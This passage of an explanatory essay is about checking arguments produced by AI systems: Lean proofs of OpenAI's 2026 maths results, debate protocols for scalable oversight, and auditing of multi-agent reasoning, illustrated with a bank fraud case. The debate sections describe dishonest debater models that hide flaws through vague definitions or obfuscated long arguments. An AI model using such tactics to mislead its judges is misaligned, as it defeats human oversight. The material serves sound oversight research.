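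The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments. Dejl and colleagues counted how often a score fell in the range for the correct label ("recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended"). These ranges overlap, so the measure is lenient.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 88% | 86% |
| New graph for every case | 84–87% | 82–86% |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 44–85% | 63–88% |

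The best variant of ArgEval did slightly better than asking the model, and the worst did far worse. The variants differ in the depth of the graph, whether the model scored the treatment itself, and whether a template written with a medical expert guided the arguments. Since the model built the graphs at temperature 1, chance may also have contributed to the differences. An error in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to, so an operator needs to test the graph before use.

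For the same reason, one correction can help many patients. Dejl and colleagues took a variant that got 80% of labels right and examined its recommendations for one elderly patient. They adjusted several base scores for one radiotherapy schedule and clarified two definitions used for surgery. These changes raised the share of correct labels over the whole test to 88%, or about 250 more of the 3,240. Such a gain may be harder to achieve in practice, because the researchers knew the right answers, and those answers came from a fixed set of rules, which a general graph can easily match.

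The correction for surgery also shows that errors can arise outside the graph. The graph already contained the right reason against operating, but the model that extracted the facts failed to detect that this reason applied to a tumour in the thalamus. Someone who checked only the arguments and the arithmetic would have found no error.

The bank could build a general graph from its fraud policy and have its staff approve the scores. A changed phone number would then count equally for every customer, and the inspector could examine the scores once instead of alert by alert. The bank wouldn't need a model to establish most of the facts, since its database records when the number changed and whether the recipient is new. But the three agents would no longer be debating this customer's case. If she had a good explanation that the policy didn't cover, the graph wouldn't include it until somebody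 added it.

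## Checking an argument without knowing how it was produced

In every test of agent B, the inspector was trying to find out what caused its answer. An examiner can also ignore the cause and check whether the argument supports the verdict. Suppose the phone number did change an hour before the payment, the recipient is new, and the bank's rule allows a freeze when there are two independent signs of fraud. The bank can then justify the freeze, whatever caused the model's answer.

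An examiner can check whether an argument is valid without knowing who or what produced it, or how. The examiner needs the argument itself and a reliable way to test it, but not the seed, the model weights or the private reasoning.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and the result doesn't depend on how the proof was produced. The check involves no sampling and isn't affected by server load or GPU type, so sceptics can repeat it on their own computers.

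OpenAI has used Lean to support results from models that outsiders can't run. It published ten such results on 1 August 2026, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI system generated the mathematical arguments, while the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

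A much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems followed on 6 October. In late November the model behind them was still not public, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have only the written proofs for the rest.

Some of those written proofs were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The kernel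 would have rejected a faithful formalisation of the faulty argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and said that only one had been formally verified.

Lean can't confirm how the model found a proof. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those failures don't affect whether a published proof is valid. The company's count allows a rough estimate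 of how often the model succeeds, but outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems it fails on without seeing them.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The proof could be valid whether or not the allegation is true.

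### A valid proof of a different statement

The kernel checks a formal statement, but a person still has to check that it means the same as the English one. Suppose the bank translated "two independent signs of fraud" into code as "at least two warnings in the file". A customer who buys a new phone might trigger one warning for a new number and another for a new device. The program would correctly confirm that the alert meets the coded rule, even though both warnings have the same innocent cause and the bank's actual rule forbids the freeze.

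*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's Lean code for its Navier–Stokes proof with the accompanying paper and finds that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of various functions than the paper does. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

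A dispute over another result concerns what the theorem states. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof is flawless. The kernel can't check that the Lean version agrees with the claims in ordinary language. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the outside assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material as mainly doing this tedious check.

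An examiner should also look for hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author leave a step unproved, though it gives a warning, and it can list every axiom a finished proof relies on.

### Why one flaw is enough

No proof checker like Lean exists for fraud alerts, so someone has to check the premises against the bank's databases. Even a sound argument doesn't settle the case, because a bank can have good reasons both to freeze an account and to leave it open. An inspector who checks only the argument for freezing won't find out what it omits. In mathematics, by contrast, a valid proof of a statement rules out a valid proof of its negation, as long as the axioms are consistent.

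In debate theory, an opponent looks for omissions and errors in an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, too many for the judge to read. If the opponent points out that step 617 is false, the judge has to check only that step. An honest debater can therefore defeat a long false argument by exposing one checkable flaw. The judge doesn't need to know how either model works or why it wrote what it did.

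In the 2018 version, honest play could require an impossible amount of computation, because the debater might have to search an enormous tree of arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power. In its simplest form, the protocol works like this:

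1. People write instructions that break the task into $T$ steps. Some of these need human judgement, such as whether an explanation is plausible.
2. Debater A carries out the instructions and publishes the result of every step.
3. Debater B names one step that A got wrong.
4. The judge checks that step, taking the earlier results as given.

If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by following the same instructions. If every step is right, B has no error to point out. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to $T$, but the judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the procedure is.

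The guarantee holds only if the instructions lead to the right answer, the judge is reliable on single steps, and $T$ is small enough for a model to work through. The bank's fraud policy might include instructions for part of the decision, such as checking whether the recipient is new, but it probably has none for weighing a customer's history against a changed phone number.

### Steps that depend on chance

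Human judgement varies, so some steps have no single correct result. If debater A reports that a fraud analyst would find the recipient suspicious, and the one analyst the judge asks disagrees, A may still have been honest. But a dishonest debater could report an unlikely result every time and attribute it to chance.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore have A state the probability of each result. A random number that neither debater controls then selects a result according to those probabilities. If B disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by repeating the judgement. Suppose A says that 70% of analysts would be suspicious and B thinks only 40% would be. Asking 100 analysts gives an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell who is closer.

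This lets models debate a random procedure without anyone reproducing the original run, because the judge tests the probability used for the draw.

It works only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. Let $O$ be the true source of judgements and $O'$ a slightly wrong version whose probabilities are off by at most $\delta$. A procedure $M$ meets the requirement with constant $K$ if

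$$\left|P(M^{O} = 1) - P(M^{O'} = 1)\right| \le K\delta$$

The judge can then tolerate an error on the order of $1/K$ in each probability. The precision of an estimate improves with the square root of the number of samples, so the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ samples. A majority vote over 1,000 judgements has a $K$ of about 25, so the judge needs hundreds of samples, up to a constant factor. If the procedure instead accepts only when all 1,000 judgements are favourable, $K$ is 1,000 and the judge needs around a million samples.

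### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater can also hide a flaw by being vague. Suppose agent B argues that the customer "regularly makes similar transfers". If agent C replies that no earlier transfer exceeded 5,000 euros, B can define "similar" as going to the same country. If C then shows that there were only two such transfers, B can switch to defining it by amount.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020. It lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Here, C would ask a copy of B from just after B made its claim what counted as "similar". The copy hasn't seen C's objections, so it can't choose the definition that would best avoid them. If its answer contradicts what B says later, C can show the judge both.

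A language model's earlier state consists of its weights, its settings and all the text it had received and written by then, including any private reasoning. With a hosted model that hides its reasoning, the bank could restore only part of this state.

The restored copy doesn't have to repeat B's original words, so cross-examination needs less determinism than an exact rerun. But if the model samples its answers, an honest debater may occasionally contradict itself by chance. C should question several copies and show the judge all their answers, since showing only the worst answer would also mislead.

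### Flaws that nobody can find

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a flaw neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge which step is wrong.

Large numbers provide an example. A computer can quickly establish that a number with 600 digits isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and divides this into claims that it has no factor in this range, none in that range, and so on. At least one of these claims is false, and the judge could check any sufficiently small range, but the honest debater can't find the right one without factoring the number. (A judge who trusted the quick test could settle this case immediately. Most disputes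 have no such test.)

Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater's earlier copies don't know where the flaw is either. The judge also can't accept the complaint that an argument must be wrong somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The simple 2023 protocol avoids the problem by fixing the instructions in advance, so the honest debater can recompute each step. The honest debater loses this protection when debaters can choose how to break up a question.

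Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with a debate protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the rounds continue until the claims are simple enough for the judge to assess.

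A simplified bet shows why this helps. Suppose one of 1,000 steps is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives every step a probability of 0.999. The prover bets that a random step is true. It gains 0.001 if it is right and loses 0.999 if it is wrong, so its expected gain is

$$\frac{999}{1000} \times 0.001 - \frac{1}{1000} \times 0.999 = 0$$

The prover can't benefit from a flaw it can't locate. If each of the 1,000 steps had an estimated 99.9% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the judge would have little reason to accept the conclusion.

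An honest prover can have the same problem. All 1,000 of its steps may be true, but if the estimator can't check them and again assigns each a probability of 0.999, the conclusion looks just as doubtful, and correcting an error of 0.001 takes a great deal of evidence. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Several independent lines of evidence for fraud could meet this requirement, but a chain in which every step is essential would not, and some true claims may have no other kind of argument. Long mathematical proofs are such chains, but Lean can handle them because its kernel leaves no doubt about any step.

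Both guarantees are mathematical results about idealised debaters. They don't show that a current language model would find the flaws an honest debater should.

### Checking arguments with current models

The practical results so far are mixed. Shu cites work by He and others (2026) on when a minority opinion should overturn the majority in a debate. In one method, a language model read the full debate log and decided. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. If every reversal either corrected a verdict or spoiled one, the model reversed about nine verdicts in every hundred, correcting about four and spoiling more than five. The same researchers also trained a more cautious classifier on 22 features of the debate. It reversed fewer wrong majorities, but 81.2% of its reversals were right.

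A full log may be too much for a model to check at once. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes AgentAuditor, which compares agents' reasoning only at the points where it diverges.

1. A language model divides each agent's reasoning into single steps.
2. Software merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree whose branches show where the agents diverge.
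3. At each split, the auditor (another language model) reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch.
4. It chooses the branch with the best facts and logic that respects the conditions of the problem.
5. If it isn't confident enough, the system follows several branches to the end and compares them in full.

In the bank's debate, the agents might agree that the number changed but disagree about whether last year's transfer makes the payment normal. The auditor would examine only that disagreement, much like a judge in debate theory who checks a single disputed step. Yang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5 percentage points higher than a majority vote and up to 3 points higher than an ordinary model judge, across five kinds of multi-agent system.

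These are modest gains on benchmarks with known answers, and the method can't catch an error that all the agents share, because their reasoning doesn't split at that point. The merging step could also hide a disagreement. "The number changed before the payment" and "the number changed after the payment" use almost the same words, so software that compares meanings only roughly might treat them as one step. To stop the auditor from siding with the majority, the researchers train it on cases where the majority was wrong. Every such example rewards choosing the minority's branch, so a bank should also test the auditor on cases where the majority was right.

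Checks that don't involve a language model avoid some of these problems. Shu replaced one judge's vote on a program with the result of running some of the program's tests. Replacing one vote can change the verdict only when the judges split four to three. Before the judges saw each other's verdicts, their majority was right on 65.3% of the programs with such a split and 85.5% of the others. The replacement raised accuracy on the four-to-three splits by 5.8 points, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Debate removed nearly all of these splits, so Shu recommends running such checks before the debate. The bank could similarly compare the agents' factual claims with its databases after call 3, before the agents read each other's arguments.

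It could also keep the debate from acting on its own conclusion. TRACE, Chang and Chang's proposed record format, is meant to let other software hold back a plan until the record supports it. In their illustration, a model predicts with high confidence that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but other scores show that it has little evidence about situations like this one. The system defers the plan, sends a drone to inspect the route, adds the new observation to the record without deleting the old entry, and approves a different route. At the bank, "escalate" would be a proposal, and the account would stay open until a separate check had confirmed the facts and the rule.

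TRACE also requires the system to classify each claim before testing it, because different claims need different evidence. A database can confirm that the number changed an hour before the payment, but it can't confirm the causal claim that freezing the account would prevent a loss. Whether the bank should freeze the account also depends on the bank's rules. Chang and Chang say that their scores measure compliance with a declared policy and aren't an objective measure of good reasoning. The flood example is invented, so it doesn't show that the checks would improve real decisions.

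### A valid case and a protected trait

In an invented example, the bank receives 200 alerts with nearly the same facts, 100 about customers with foreign-sounding names and 100 about other customers. Its policy permits either freezing the account or phoning the customer in such cases. The debate system freezes 60 accounts in the first group and 30 in the second. Each freeze comes with true facts and an argument that satisfies the policy.

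An inspector who checked the 90 arguments one by one would find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the inspector compares the two groups, including the 110 customers whose accounts the bank didn't freeze. If the bank had frozen the first group's accounts at the same rate as the second's, about 30 of the first group's 60 freezes wouldn't have happened, but the inspector can't tell from the arguments which 30. To find out whether the names caused the difference, the inspector has to rerun alerts through the debate with only the name changed.

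A theorem is true regardless of why somebody set out to prove it, but a freeze that the policy permits can still be discriminatory if the bank chose it because of the customer's origin. A proof that Lean accepts is also valid even if a model needed 10,000 attempts to find it. But if the bank reruns its debate for certain customers until it gets a sound argument for freezing, those customers have had less chance of avoiding a freeze than everyone else, even though the argument may pass every check.

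A stricter policy that allowed only one verdict for each set of facts would reduce the problem. An examiner who had confirmed the facts and the rule would then know that the customer's name couldn't have changed the verdict given those facts. But the name could still have influenced which facts the agents looked for. An agent that searches five years of payments for one customer and five weeks for another will find more signs of fraud in the longer history, and all of them may be true.
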